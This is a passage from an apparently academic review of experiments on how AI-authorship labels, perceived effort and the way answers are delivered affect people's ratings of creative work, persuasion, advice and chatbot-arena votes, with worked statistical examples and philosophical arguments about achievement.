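The second row fits the effort view. Readers enjoyed the story less under the AI byline, and lower assumed effort can account for the whole drop. The first row is much odder. Taken literally, it means the AI byline lowered the rating of "The Endless Summer" by a whole point by making the story seem effortless, then raised it by the same amount in some other way that nobody has identified.

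A simpler explanation is that the cause runs the other way. Suppose that neither the byline nor the assumed effort affects enjoyment at all, and that some readers just like the story more than others do. Suppose too that readers assume machines write quickly, and that those who like a story assume it took longer to write. Let a be the amount by which the AI byline lowers the estimated time, and b the extra enjoyment that goes with each extra unit of estimated time among readers who saw the same byline. The analysis will then report a loss of a × b through effort. Because the byline really makes no difference in total, the analysis has to balance this with an equal gain from elsewhere:

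0 = −(a × b) + (a × b)

"The Endless Summer" comes very close to this pattern. That doesn't prove the supposition, and there were too few readers to show that the two stories really differed. But readers enjoyed this story just as much under the AI byline, and the analysis still found a substantial loss through effort, so such a loss is poor evidence that effort caused anything.

The same objection applies to the effort ratings in Bellaiche's second study and to the experiments in which Raj and colleagues found that perceived effort could account for the penalty. Asking about effort before asking for the rating would not solve the problem, because readers would already have seen the work, and their opinion of it could still shape their guess about effort. The question might also prompt them to think about effort when they otherwise wouldn't.

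### Stating the effort separately from the author

Researchers can avoid the problem by randomly assigning how much effort each rater is told a work took, as Kruger and colleagues did. In studies of AI output, they also have to vary the stated effort independently of the stated author. If every picture labeled "AI" is said to have taken ten seconds and every picture labeled "human" ten hours, raters' beliefs about effort and authorship still change together, and the experiment can't separate their effects any better than one that uses labels alone. Some raters therefore have to be told that a human made the work quickly, and others that an AI made it with a lot of effort.

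In *Is AI-assisted Creativity an "Original Sin"?*, Kamper, Lin and Holyoak (2025) varied effort and authorship separately. They started from a real dispute about effort. In 2022 Jason Allen won a prize at the Colorado State Fair with a picture he had made with 624 prompts to the image generator Midjourney and then edited in Photoshop. The US Copyright Office refused to register it because the Midjourney image was not an original work of human authorship.

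To find out whether ordinary people reason in the same way, Kamper and colleagues told students about an artist called Alex, who made a digital image and later produced a second version by hand. Some students read that Alex had made the first image with drawing tools, while others read that Alex had prompted an AI. (An AI had generated all of the first images.) In the second of two studies, 119 students also read that Alex had spent less than 1 hour, 10 hours or 100 hours on the first image. They then rated how far the second version transformed the first, how much it changed the first image's essence, and how much creativity had gone into making it.

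The hours Alex had spent on the first image made no significant difference to ratings of transformation or essence. They made a small difference to creativity, but the longest time got the lowest rating, contrary to the effort view. Creativity averaged 2.19 out of 5 for less than an hour, 2.21 for 10 hours and 2.10 for 100 hours. Whether Alex had used AI made no reliable difference to creativity in this study, and the hours had much the same effect whether Alex had spent them drawing or prompting. Ratings depended mainly on how much the second version visibly differed from the first. Creativity averaged 1.23 when Alex had changed nothing and 3.34 when Alex had changed a lot.

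This result counts against the view that people automatically reward labour. Kamper and colleagues suggest that observers may associate creativity with spontaneity, which resembles Cho and Schwarz's point about talent. But the students rated the second image, and Alex had spent the hours on the first. A student who thought that Alex had done the creative part during those 100 hours could reasonably give the later edit less credit. The students also never rated how good the pictures were or how much they liked them. Alex was a person in every version of the story, so the study provides little evidence about how people judge work that a machine did alone.

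None of these experiments has randomised effort and authorship separately while asking people to rate the quality of a finished AI work. *Know Your Author* lists directly manipulating perceived effort, for both human and AI work, as a priority for future research. In their review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, Bianchi, Branchini and colleagues (2025) also treat it as an open question whether information about effort and time would reduce people's aversion to AI art.

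Such an experiment would have to specify whose effort is being described. "This picture took 20 hours" could describe a person revising prompts or a computer running overnight, and raters may care only about the person's effort. The experiment would also have to check that raters believed the claim. Most people know that a chatbot can write a sonnet in seconds, so a reader told that one took 18 hours may suspect that the researchers invented the number or that the computer malfunctioned.

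## The view that the penalty is shallow or limited to some tasks

Sceptics accept that people often say they like a work less when they think an AI made it, but doubt that this matters much. They think an AI label changes what people say about a work more than what they do with it, and that it changes neither for many kinds of work.

### Paying for the end of a story

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested this with 654 Americans. Everyone read a short biography of the writer Jason Brown and then the first part of a story that GPT-4 had written in his style, about a professor troubled by the rise of AI. The researchers told half the participants that ChatGPT was the author and let the other half believe it was Brown. They stopped the story just as the professor began replying to a student who had used AI for an assignment, and asked participants what they would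 give to read the rest.

Participants could offer part of a fifty-cent bonus and, separately, up to six minutes of work transcribing text to read the ending. The researchers explained that they would pick money or work at random and then draw a random amount of it. Participants who had offered at least that amount would give exactly that amount and read the ending, while the rest would give nothing and not read it.

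Under these rules, a reader does best to offer exactly what the ending is worth to her. Suppose that is 20 cents. If she offers 10 and the price turns out to be 15, she misses an ending she would have bought at that price. If she offers 40, she may have to pay 35 for an ending worth 20.

Readers who saw the AI label rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower on an index of seven judgements, and rated its authenticity about 0.8 points lower out of 10. But they offered almost as much money and time. Readers who credited Brown offered 18.0 cents and 2.34 minutes on average, and those who credited ChatGPT offered 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes less. The two groups also spent about the same time reading.

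Abel and Johnson then asked participants whether they would have offered a different amount if the other kind of author had written the story. About 36% said they would pay more for human writing, most often because they find it more meaningful. Among them, those who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who didn't, but offered about as much money.

The apparent gap between principles and behavior is harder to interpret because participants stated their preference after seeing the label and rating the story. Someone who had just disliked a story by ChatGPT may have been more willing to say that human writing is worth more, which would exaggerate the ratings gap among people who said so.

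### Could Abel and Johnson have found a small effect?

People who think the penalty is real can reply that offers of money are too coarse a measure to detect it. Michigan Ross puts the average penalty in the ratings collected by Raj and colleagues at 6.2%. Offers for the story's ending varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.5 cents, and much of that variation probably had little to do with the story, since some people care more than others about ten cents.

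The AI label lowered offers by an estimated 0.226 cents, with a standard error of 1.300 cents, which is how much the estimate would typically vary across repeats of the experiment with new people. The 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 2.8 cents to a rise of 2.3 cents. A 6.2% drop would be 1.1 cents, well within that range.

The chance of detecting a true effect at the usual 5% threshold is approximately:

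P(Z > 1.96 − effect ÷ standard error), where Z follows the standard normal distribution

Offers may not change by the same percentage as ratings, so the table compares three assumptions about how the label affects them. The second assumption uses Abel and Johnson's finding that readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more.

| Assumed effect of the AI label on offers | Drop in offers | Chance of detecting it |
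|---|---|---|
| The same percentage drop as in Raj's ratings (6.2%) | 1.1 cents | 14% |
| The drop that the lower story ratings would predict | 1.3 cents | 18% |
| The same drop in standard deviations as the story ratings (0.28) | 4.6 cents | 94% |

The experiment would probably have missed a 6% effect. Detecting one 80% of the time would take about 7,000 participants. The experiment is good evidence that the label affects offers less than ratings, relative to how much each normally varies, but not that the label has no effect on offers.

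### A market for computer games

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) also used real money in *Creative destruction*. Participants designed simple computer games by instructing an AI coding agent, while an AI designed others on its own. Buyers then stated how much they would pay to play a game for at least a minute instead of the plain version it was based on. The researchers told some buyers how each game had been designed and left the others to guess.

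Buyers who weren't told who designed each game offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human-designed ones. Buyers who were told offered 6.0 cents more. The first group couldn't tell the two kinds of game apart, so their offers didn't reflect guesses about who designed the games. The second group later remembered the designer correctly for 92.8% of games.

The change of 0.8 cents is small, but the estimate is imprecise. Its p-value of 0.79 implies a standard error of about 3 cents. In the first of the three studies, the average offer was 37 cents for a human-designed game and 47 cents for an AI-designed one, so a 6% penalty would be less than 3 cents and easy to miss. Both labels also mentioned AI, as either "an AI on its own" or "another participant who worked with an AI". Raj's readers penalized AI-assisted stories about as much as AI-written ones. If these buyers did the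 same, the two penalties would largely cancel out.

Buyers who knew that AI had designed a game still offered more for it than for games designed by people, so any penalty was too small to outweigh the AI's better designs.

### Judging a message and being persuaded by it

A label may also change people's opinion of a message without changing how much it persuades them. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message by GPT-4o. The researchers chose policies that few people have firm views on, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, so that the labels would have a good chance of making a difference.

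Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The rise was 1.04 points smaller when the message was credited to an expert AI than to a human policy expert, with a 95% interval from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 points larger. The rise differed by only 0.11 points between the AI label and no label. About nine in ten participants believed the label they saw, so disbelief can't explain much of the labels' small effect.

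This is good evidence against a large effect, but the interval is still consistent with the AI label removing almost 30% of the persuasion. When the researchers excluded participants who had not believed their label, the gap grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. That comparison is less reliable because the exclusion removed 74 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group. Older participants did respond about 3 points less to the AI label than to the human one.

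*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a better sample of 3,861 British adults, drawn from a panel recruited through randomly selected addresses. Participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, on a page that looked like BBC News. For half of them, the article was labeled as generated by ChatGPT. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy, but had no detectable effect on support for the policy.

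This fits the sceptics' view, but Wang and colleagues had no group that skipped the article. We therefore don't know whether reading it changed anyone's support, and if it didn't, there was no influence for the label to weaken.

Familiarity with AI also reduced the accuracy penalty, which was 0.16 points smaller among participants who first read a short explanation of generative AI. The survey took place in mid-2024, when about half of those asked had heard little or nothing about the technology, so the penalty may be smaller today. However, Raj and colleagues found no such reduction when they gave readers an article praising AI's abilities.

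In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked with the same flattering chatbot, some under a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. Here too, the warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

This is only limited reassurance about human feedback, because ratings are statements of opinion, and labels have their clearest effects on stated opinions.

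### An early result that its authors withdrew

Some early evidence for this view came from the team that later reported the penalty in fourteen of sixteen experiments. In their 2023 working paper, *Art-ificial Intelligence*, Raj and colleagues had 1,383 Americans each read a factual or fictional ChatGPT story about the moon landing, Amelia Earhart's disappearance or the Mona Lisa. Crediting the story to ChatGPT instead of "an author" did not significantly change ratings of creativity, quality or enjoyment.

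In a second experiment, 1,342 people rated ChatGPT's poems slightly lower (0.14 to 0.18 standard deviations) when they saw the AI label. The drop came mainly from first-person poems. The researchers suggested that readers object when a machine imitates human experience.

Raj and colleagues withdrew the paper in June 2024, saying that its findings did not accurately reflect their new data. They kept the poetry experiment in their later set of sixteen experiments. They treated the story experiment as a pilot and left it out of their combined estimate because it included non-fiction. Adding it back gives similar results.

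Chance probably doesn't explain the missing penalty in the story experiment. With 1,383 readers, the researchers had about a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as their later average of 0.24 standard deviations. The inclusion of factual stories doesn't explain it either, because the label's effect was no different for fiction.

Novelty may be part of the explanation. ChatGPT was only a few months old in March 2023, and readers may have been curious about its stories or impressed that it could write them. If so, the penalty grew as people became used to AI, whereas the British survey suggests that familiarity reduces it. The choice of stories may also have mattered, because there were only three topics and the label's effect on creativity ratings varied between them. Nobody has repeated the original experiment with the same stories, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

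Readers can also react differently to AI authorship when the average penalty is near zero. *Know Your Author* found no reliable penalty overall, but readers with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend a story when the byline named Claude, while readers with a high opinion were not. The average penalty may therefore depend on who takes part as well as what they read.

### Advice from machines

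If people object to machines only in some roles, there should be others in which they prefer them, most obviously giving factual and numerical advice. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, a pattern they called "algorithm appreciation".

More recent evidence that an AI label makes people favor advice is weak. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-examines a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli, Daneshjou, Gerstenberg and Zou. Participants answered a question, received advice labeled as coming from a human or an AI, and could then revise their answer. The advice was the same under both labels, and participants revised their answers by similar amounts, showing no clear penalty or preference for AI.

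In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) studied a task that combines numbers with judgement about a person's situation. They presented the same facts and recommendations in the style of an AI assistant, a financial planner or an online forum. Their 285 participants saw true labels, false labels or none.

Compared with no label, a true AI label raised ratings of how well the AI-style advice fitted the person's situation by 0.40 standard deviations. People may have liked being told where the advice came from, whether or not the source was AI, because false labels crediting the same advice to a planner or a forum raised ratings of fit by 0.42. The false labels also raised ratings of overall quality. Fit was the only one of ten ratings that the true labels significantly changed, so that result could be due to chance.

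People rate AI more favorably in live conversations. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with an AI or a person, and those who talked with the AI knew it was an AI. Participants judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but donations did not differ between the two groups. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also reports that people found AI advisers more persuasive and reliable.

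These results can't be attributed to the label, because the AI and human advisers behaved differently. In the donation experiment, the AI shared more facts and justified its recommendations more often. In the other experiment, the AI's messages were about four times as long as the humans'. The experiments do show that people who know an adviser is a machine can still rate it above a person.

### A penalty for machines or a premium for people?

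When people rate a work higher under a human label than under an AI label, they may be lowering their rating for the AI or raising it for the person. Researchers disagree about which, and many common experimental designs can't distinguish the two.

Choices between two works, such as those that Haverals and Martin collected, can't separate a penalty from a premium. Ratings of single works can rise or fall independently, but they need a reference point, which a group without labels can provide:

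human label − AI label = (human label − no label) + (no label − AI label)

Each term is the average rating under that condition. The first bracket is the human premium and the second is the AI penalty. An experiment with only the two labeled groups measures the sum of the premium and the penalty.

So far, the few experiments with an unlabeled group disagree. Wang and colleagues found that people gave lower accuracy ratings with an AI label than with none, which looks like a penalty, but the study had no human-label group. Nahar and colleagues found the opposite pattern for flawed arguments, where people rated unlabeled comments about as badly as those labeled AI. The policy-message experiment and *Know Your Author* showed neither a clear penalty nor a clear premium.

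What unlabeled readers assume may explain some of this disagreement. Suppose that a share p of them take the author to be human and the rest assume an AI, and that both groups rate the work exactly as they would with the matching label. Then:

no label = p × human label + (1 − p) × AI label

AI penalty = p × (human label − AI label)

human premium = (1 − p) × (human label − AI label)

If 90% of readers assume that an unlabeled text has a human author, 90% of the gap between ratings of human-labeled and AI-labeled text will look like a penalty for AI. The fewer readers who assume this, the more of the gap will look like a premium for people. Readers of a page that resembles BBC News probably assume that a journalist wrote it, so the penalty in the British survey could partly be the loss of a human premium. In the policy-message experiment, 39% of readers who saw no label thought a human had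 written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

*Beauty Is Human* (2026) makes the related point that experiments with labels don't show how people form a belief about the author when there is no label. Researchers therefore need to show readers unlabeled work and ask who they think wrote it, preferably after they have rated it so that the question doesn't influence the rating.

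Researchers also need to show each participant only one kind of label, or none, so that warnings on some works don't make the unlabeled ones seem more credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews research that found this effect when only some items carried a warning. In another experiment it describes, crediting Airbnb profiles to AI lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles.

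## The view that authorship and effort are part of a work's value

Some readers of the experiments by Raj and colleagues see nothing unfair in the results. Nathan Murray and Elisa Tersigni, who work on English literature, defend the penalty for AI authorship in Open Forum's *Of art and artifice*. They start from an example that the economist Thorstein Veblen used in 1899, a handmade silver spoon and a machine-made copy in base metal that looks the same. Veblen argued that people prefer the handmade spoon largely because it displays wealth. Murray and Tersigni reply that people also value the labour and skill that went into it. If the same is true of poems, a reader who thinks less of a poem on learning that a machine wrote it is not making a mistake.

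That defence could mean that people value the labour in the spoon for itself, or that they take it as a sign that the spoon is well made. In *Effort in Aesthetic Appreciation*, Arielli (2024) asks whether effort in art only indicates quality or has value of its own. Someone who has inspected the spoon closely enough no longer needs labour as a sign of quality, but may still value it for itself.

### The work as an achievement

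The argument that a work's history is part of its value comes largely from debates about forgery. In 1937 a Rotterdam museum unveiled *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*, which a leading authority called Vermeer's masterpiece. The painter was in fact Han van Meegeren, a Dutchman who resented critics for ignoring his own work. He confessed after the war, while facing charges of selling a national treasure. The confession did not change how the picture looked, so the writer Arthur Koestler held that its origin had no bearing on its aesthetic merit.

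In *Artistic Crimes*, the philosopher Denis Dutton (1979) replied with an imaginary piano recording. A listener admires the pianist's speed until a friend explains that the pianist played at practice tempo and engineers sped up the tape. The listener's enthusiasm disappears, though the sound is the same. Dutton thinks the listener is right to be disappointed, because he was admiring something he thought the pianist had done. On this account, every work of art is the result of a human performance. To judge a performance, people need some idea of what the performer did and what made it difficult, so if they are wrong about a work's origin, they misunderstand what they are judging.

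Dutton also considers an object that people admire as a carving until they learn that nature made it. They can still call it "angular" or "fragile", but not "economical" or "witty", because those words imply that somebody made a choice. The same test is useful for rating scales, since "readable" describes a text regardless of who wrote it, while "creative" may partly describe the writer.

The achievement argument supports judging machine work differently more clearly than it supports judging it lower. Dutton allows that the engineers' editing may deserve its own admiration, and he criticises people who decide that a picture is worthless once they learn it is a forgery. The case for a lower judgement comes from the philosopher Kendall Walton, whom Dutton quotes. Walton remarks that if God is all-powerful, making the Grand Canyon was hardly an achievement, because it was "too easy to be impressive".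 The same reasoning may apply to a sonnet that a chatbot writes in four seconds.

Arielli doubts that AI work is as easy as it looks. Artists may labour over their prompts, and many people built the models and produced the texts and pictures used to train them. Arielli calls this "distributed effort", but he also explains why people may refuse to count it. They usually credit an artist only with what she did after taking up her tradition, since earlier artists were not trying to make her picture. If people counted those earlier contributions for a machine, they would have to count them for human artists too, and much of the gap between the two would remain.

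A work can also be an achievement without taking many hours. Lucio Fontana made some of his best-known works by slashing a canvas, and Arielli notes that the achievement lay in thinking of the gesture. Renaissance writers admired *sprezzatura*, an ease that hides the work behind it. The achievement argument is therefore consistent with Cho and Schwarz's finding that people who have talent in mind do not reward effort, and it gives little support to a rater who favours an answer merely because it took longer.

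### Do people value works this way?

*Art and authenticity* (Newman and Bloom, 2012) reports five experiments on why people value originals more than identical duplicates. *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (Jarrett, 2012) describes one in which 180 people estimated the value of two similar paintings of a covered bridge. The half who read that two artists had happened to paint the same scene gave the paintings similar values. The half who read that one artist had copied the other valued the original especially high and the copy especially low.

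In the last experiment, 256 people read about a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture, either largely by hand or with machinery. Working by hand raised the estimated value of the sculpture much more than that of the furniture. In *The duality of art*, Newman (2013) reports that the artist's physical contact with a work raised its value even when the total effort stayed the same. He attributes this to a belief in contagion, the idea that touch transfers some of a person's essence. The same belief would also explain why people refuse to wear a sweater that Hitler touched.

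These results suggest that a machine's poem could lose value because it has no human author, even if everyone agreed that it had taken great effort. But the results come from imaginary cases, and someone who estimates what a painting is worth may only be guessing its market price.

They also can't show that people are right to value works this way. According to Pacific Standard's *Why Original Artworks Move Us More Than Reproductions*, Newman stresses that his findings concern what people think makes originals valuable, not what actually does. *The Vanity of Small Differences* defends contagion up to a point, arguing that even if it rests on magical thinking, it doesn't clearly lead people to misjudge art.

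The argument is weaker outside art. *The Mind in the Object* reports that people give special value to human expression in symbolic objects but not in functional ones, which fits Newman and Bloom's result for furniture. Most chatbot answers are more like functional objects. Apologies and letters of condolence are exceptions, because their value depends on somebody meaning them. But Zhu and colleagues found their largest label effect for news summaries, which are functional, and respect for human achievement is a poor justification for that effect.

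### Effort as evidence of quality

A rater who cares only about the text can still have a reason to consider effort. She may misjudge the text's quality because she is tired or doesn't know the subject. If work that took more effort is usually better, knowing that someone worked hard on this text is evidence of its quality, and she should combine that evidence with her own reading.

Suppose that her expectation and her reading both have normally distributed errors. Precision is one divided by the variance, so it is high when the errors are small. Her best estimate is then a weighted average:

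rating = w × expected quality + (1 − w) × her reading

w = precision of expectation ÷ (precision of expectation + precision of reading)

Suppose also that quick work averages 3.0, work that took a lot of effort averages 3.5, and she puts this text at 4.0 from reading it. The table shows what she should answer.

| Precision of her reading | If she thinks the work was quick | If she thinks it was laboured | Difference |
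|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the expectation's | 3.20 | 3.60 | 0.40 |
| Equal to the expectation's | 3.50 | 3.75 | 0.25 |
| Four times the expectation's | 3.80 | 3.90 | 0.10 |

The text and her reading of it are the same in every row. In an experiment that changed only the stated effort, a moderately confident rater who made the best possible use of what she knew would still shift her rating by a quarter of a point. A shift in ratings therefore does not by itself show bad reasoning. Under the model, effort cues should also matter more when quality is harder to see, as Kruger and colleagues found with their blurred photograph of armour.

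The formula can also be used to work out what belief would justify a given penalty. Raj and colleagues found an average penalty of about 0.3 points out of 7. If readers trusted their expectations and their reading equally, that penalty would be justified if they expected AI stories to be about 0.6 points worse than human ones. If their reading was four times as precise as their expectations, they would have to expect a gap of about 1.5 points. Expecting a gap of 0.6 seems reasonable for 2023, when those experiments began, but 1.5 would be hard to defend unless the reader had seen some very bad AI stories.

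### When the evidence is out of date or irrelevant

All of this assumes that the half-point difference is real. Arielli describes a 2014 study in which people wrote poems either alone or in groups of three. Raters who didn't know how many people had written each poem rated the two kinds similarly. Raters who believed a poem had one author rated it higher than those who believed it had three, apparently because they thought three authors would each have put in less effort. If the blind ratings are a fair guide, the number of authors didn't predict quality, and raters should not have adjusted for it.

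The link between time and effort may likewise hold for people but fail for machines. A person who spends longer on an essay has often planned and revised it. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) explains that a chatbot's answer may be slow because the company's servers are busy, or appear at once because the system has stored an earlier answer. Response time can be informative, since developers build reasoning models to spend more computation before they reply, but a rater would need to know what caused a wait before treating it as evidence. People do seem to distinguish between kinds of task. The paper cites earlier research in which people judged slow predictions by algorithms to be less accurate, because they thought prediction should be easy for an algorithm.

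Authorship may be just as unreliable a sign of quality. Workers in the study by Zhu and colleagues slightly favoured the AI texts when they saw no labels, but marked them down once they saw true labels. If the unlabelled choices reflect quality, a well-informed rater had no reason to do so. Some workers may have reasoned sensibly from outdated experience of worse AI writing.

Murray and Tersigni face a related difficulty, since research they mention suggests that general readers may prefer AI poems to more demanding human ones. This undercuts the idea that a human byline is a sign that readers will enjoy a poem more, but someone can still value the poem as a human achievement.

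### What the rater was asked

The philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. According to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he distinguishes a neutral sense of the word, in which a coin can be biased, from a critical one. Attribution bias is a bias in the neutral sense, but criticising raters for it is justified only if they have broken a norm.

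The reviewer adds that people who follow misleading evidence are not biased, and gives the example of those who once concluded from what they could see that the sun goes round the earth. A reader who believes an experimenter's false label is in much the same position, since her rating is wrong only because the experimenter misled her.

Whether a rater should count a text's history, meaning who wrote it and how, depends on the question she is asked. Two identical texts by different authors are equally easy to read, but one may show more skill. A rater asked how impressive a story is as a piece of writing may therefore count its history. If she is asked whether the story is coherent, she may use its history as evidence when she is unsure, but she has no reason to give it extra marks for that history.

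Raters do not seem to keep these questions apart. In the experiments by Raj and colleagues, the AI label lowered readers' ratings of artistry and coherence by about the same amount. If readers had been marking AI down only for lack of achievement, the penalty should have been larger for artistry. They may have used the label as evidence about both qualities, or let their opinion of the author affect their judgment of the text.

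The achievement argument is weakest when a belief about origin changes what people report about the words themselves. Participants in the study by Nahar and colleagues rated the same fallacies as more logical when they were labeled as human. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that voters more often called an identical answer incomplete or incorrect when it appeared all at once. By Dutton's test, the accuracy of such descriptions does not depend on the text's origin. Raters who were unable to check the text could still treat its origin as evidence about it, but Nahar's participants could read the flawed reasoning themselves.

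### What the answer is for

Even a rater who uses effort correctly can spoil a set of ratings. Suppose that 100 people rate a text, each trusting expectation and reading equally, and that their reading errors are independent. Each rightly moves her own rating by 0.25 points when told that the work was laboured, so the average moves by 0.25 too. But 100 readings together are far more precise than one, and someone who had all of them should give the shared expectation very little weight:

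correct shift for the group = 0.5 × 1 ÷ (1 + 100) ≈ 0.005

If 100 raters share an expectation, averaging their ratings counts it 100 times. A researcher or developer who plans to combine many ratings therefore needs each rater to judge the text without factoring in that expectation, even though factoring it in would be sensible for someone deciding alone. The same applies to preference data, where one widely shared belief about effort could affect a very large number of comparisons.

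Whether to adjust ratings for raters' beliefs about authorship depends on how the ratings will be used. A publisher who must print "written by AI" on a book's cover should want ratings from people who have seen those words, because buyers will see them. The same ratings would mislead a researcher who wanted to know whether the model writes as well as a novelist. Chen, Zhu and Zheng draw a similar distinction for chatbot leaderboards. The way an answer arrives on screen distorts the results if a leaderboard is meant to measure the quality of the text, but it belongs in the score if the leaderboard is meant to measure the service that users experience.

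## Whether beliefs about effort reach the votes that rank and train models

A dislike of machine-made work should cancel out of a vote between two AI answers, while a reward for apparent effort may not. A simple model makes both points exact. Suppose that an answer's appeal to a voter is:

appeal = q − d × m + e

Here q is the quality the voter sees in the text, and m is how sure the voter is that a machine wrote it, from 0 to 1. The deduction for certain machine authorship is d, and e is the credit for effort cues. The chance that answer A beats answer B is a logistic function σ of the difference in appeal, just as a reward model's predicted picks depend on the difference between two scores:

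P(A beats B) = σ[(q_A − q_B) − d × (m_A − m_B) + (e_A − e_B)]

Arena voters know that both answers come from AI, so m is 1 for both and the deduction cancels out, whatever the value of d. The effort term cancels out only if the two answers seem to have taken equal effort, and telling voters that both come from AI doesn't make them seem that way.

The cancellation depends on voters taking the same fixed amount off every AI answer. A voter who thinks AI prose is generally overrated might instead mark each answer down by a tenth of its perceived quality. That would shrink the gap between the answers and bring the vote closer to even, but the better answer would still be more likely to win.

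### When human answers join the comparison

If a developer mixes human-written answers into the comparisons and raters can tell which they are, m differs between the two answers and the deduction, d, affects the comparison. The experiments with true and swapped labels give a rough estimate of d. The AI text's advantage is its quality advantage minus d under true labels and plus d under swapped labels. So d is half the change in log-odds between the two conditions, where the log-odds of a share p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

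For the news summaries in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, where the AI's share rose from 39.2% to 76.5%, this gives d ≈ 0.81. For Haverals and Martin's bus stories, it gives 0.28. Both figures include any bonus for the human label. The table uses the larger figure and assumes that A and B are equally good. The effort credit of 0.5 is an arbitrary example.

| What the voter believes | A's effort credit minus B's | Chance that A wins |
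|---|---|---|
| AI wrote both | 0 | 50% |
| AI wrote both | 0.5 | 62% |
| AI wrote A, a person wrote B | 0 | 31% |
| AI wrote A, a person wrote B | 0.5 | 42% |

Without labels, raters have to guess who wrote an answer, and even a confident guess may not decide their vote. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) paired AI answers with real answers from the question sites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They asked 100 annotators which answer looked more human-written and which they would rather like or endorse. The annotators judged the AI answer less human in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred it in 60.4%. If they did penalise answers for seeming machine-written, the AI answers' other advantages usually outweighed the penalty. Both questions appeared on the same screen, so the question about authorship may have influenced the annotators' preferences.

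### The same answer, streamed or shown at once

The best evidence that something like an effort cue reaches real votes comes from compar:IA, a public arena that the French Ministry of Culture runs. Chatbots normally stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. In March 2026, compar:IA began storing recent answers and reusing some of them to save money.

The site accidentally ran a randomised experiment on how an answer appears. When a visitor's opening prompt matched one that the same model had answered recently, the site randomly chose between having the model write a fresh answer, which streamed as usual, and replaying a stored one. The developers meant replays to appear gradually too, but the server cut their pauses short. Half of all replays finished within 0.3 seconds, while the median fresh answer to the same set of prompts took 4.3 seconds.

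In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen and colleagues analysed the results up to 18 May. They used the public logs to identify 11,699 answers the site could have replayed, and found that it had replayed 65% of them. The developers seem to have raised the probability of a replay in early April, so every comparison holds the week fixed.

The researchers checked the draw in several ways. In the logs, 93% of replays matched an earlier fresh answer word for word, and the rest probably came from conversations missing from the public release. For the same model and prompt, replayed answers were only 1.3% longer than fresh ones. Replays were also unrelated to the time of day, the visitor's experience with the site and the side of the screen the answer appeared on. These checks can't rule out every difference, but they suggest that who got a replay is unlikely to explain a large effect.

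Replays won 22% of the 474 decisive votes between a replay and a fresh answer. In the main estimate, which compares answers to the same prompt and accounts for which two models were competing, replays won decisive votes 25.8 percentage points less often than fresh answers did, with a standard error of 4.4 points. Leaving out prompts whose answers might go out of date, such as a request for today's date, hardly changed this estimate.

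Since every replay had once been a fresh answer, the researchers could also compare votes on the same text. Among the 265 texts that received decisive votes in both forms, a text won on average 57% of its decisive votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared all at once. This comparison was not randomized in the same way, because the fresh showing usually came first, but it rules out the possibility that replayed answers lost because they were worse written.

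Part of the penalty comes from contrast. A replay is already complete while the other answer is still appearing, which may make the other answer look more considered. Visitors to compar:IA can also give a thumbs-up to a single answer, so the researchers could measure the penalty when both answers were replays. Fresh answers beside other fresh answers got a thumbs-up 5.6% of the time. The rate for replays was 3.0 percentage points lower beside a fresh answer and 1.4 points lower beside another replay. Contrast made the penalty about twice as large but doesn't explain all of it.

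### Voters' reasons

Visitors can explain their votes by attaching tags. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more or less often they attached each tag to a replay than to a fresh answer.

| Tag | Same prompt | Same text |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −21.0 | −23.2 |
| Superficial | +12.7 | +12.2 |
| Incorrect | +8.0 | +7.0 |

The speed at which an answer appears doesn't affect whether it is correct. Voters may have sincerely misjudged the replays, or they may have already disliked them and chosen a reason that sounded respectable. Either way, it would be a mistake to read the tags as descriptions of the text.

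The tags also count against what compar:IA's designers had expected, that faster answers might seem "more fluent or reliable". If speed made answers seem more competent, it should have helped the replays, but they lost badly.

These votes fit the labour illusion, in which people reward work they can see. Text that appears gradually looks as if the model is composing it for the visitor, while text that appears in a fraction of a second may look like a stock reply. But gradual text may instead be easier to read. Readers may follow the words as they arrive but skim a finished block, miss part of the answer and judge it incomplete.

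The compar:IA data can't be used to separate these explanations, because the site simultaneously changed the speed of the text, the way it appeared and the time available for reading it. The site also never asked voters how much work they thought the model had done. Researchers could help separate the explanations by telling some readers in an experiment that software sets the pace. For now, the replay effect shows that delivery changes votes on identical words, but not that beliefs about effort are the reason.

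Even the tag "superficial" is ambiguous. A rater might choose it because the answer seemed to lack effort, or because they had read only half of it.

### Longer waits win no votes

If voters treat time as a sign of effort, they should prefer a slow answer to a fast one of the same quality. In a laboratory study, *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), participants found answers more thoughtful after waits of 9 or 20 seconds than after 2. Chen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in compar:IA votes between two streamed answers.

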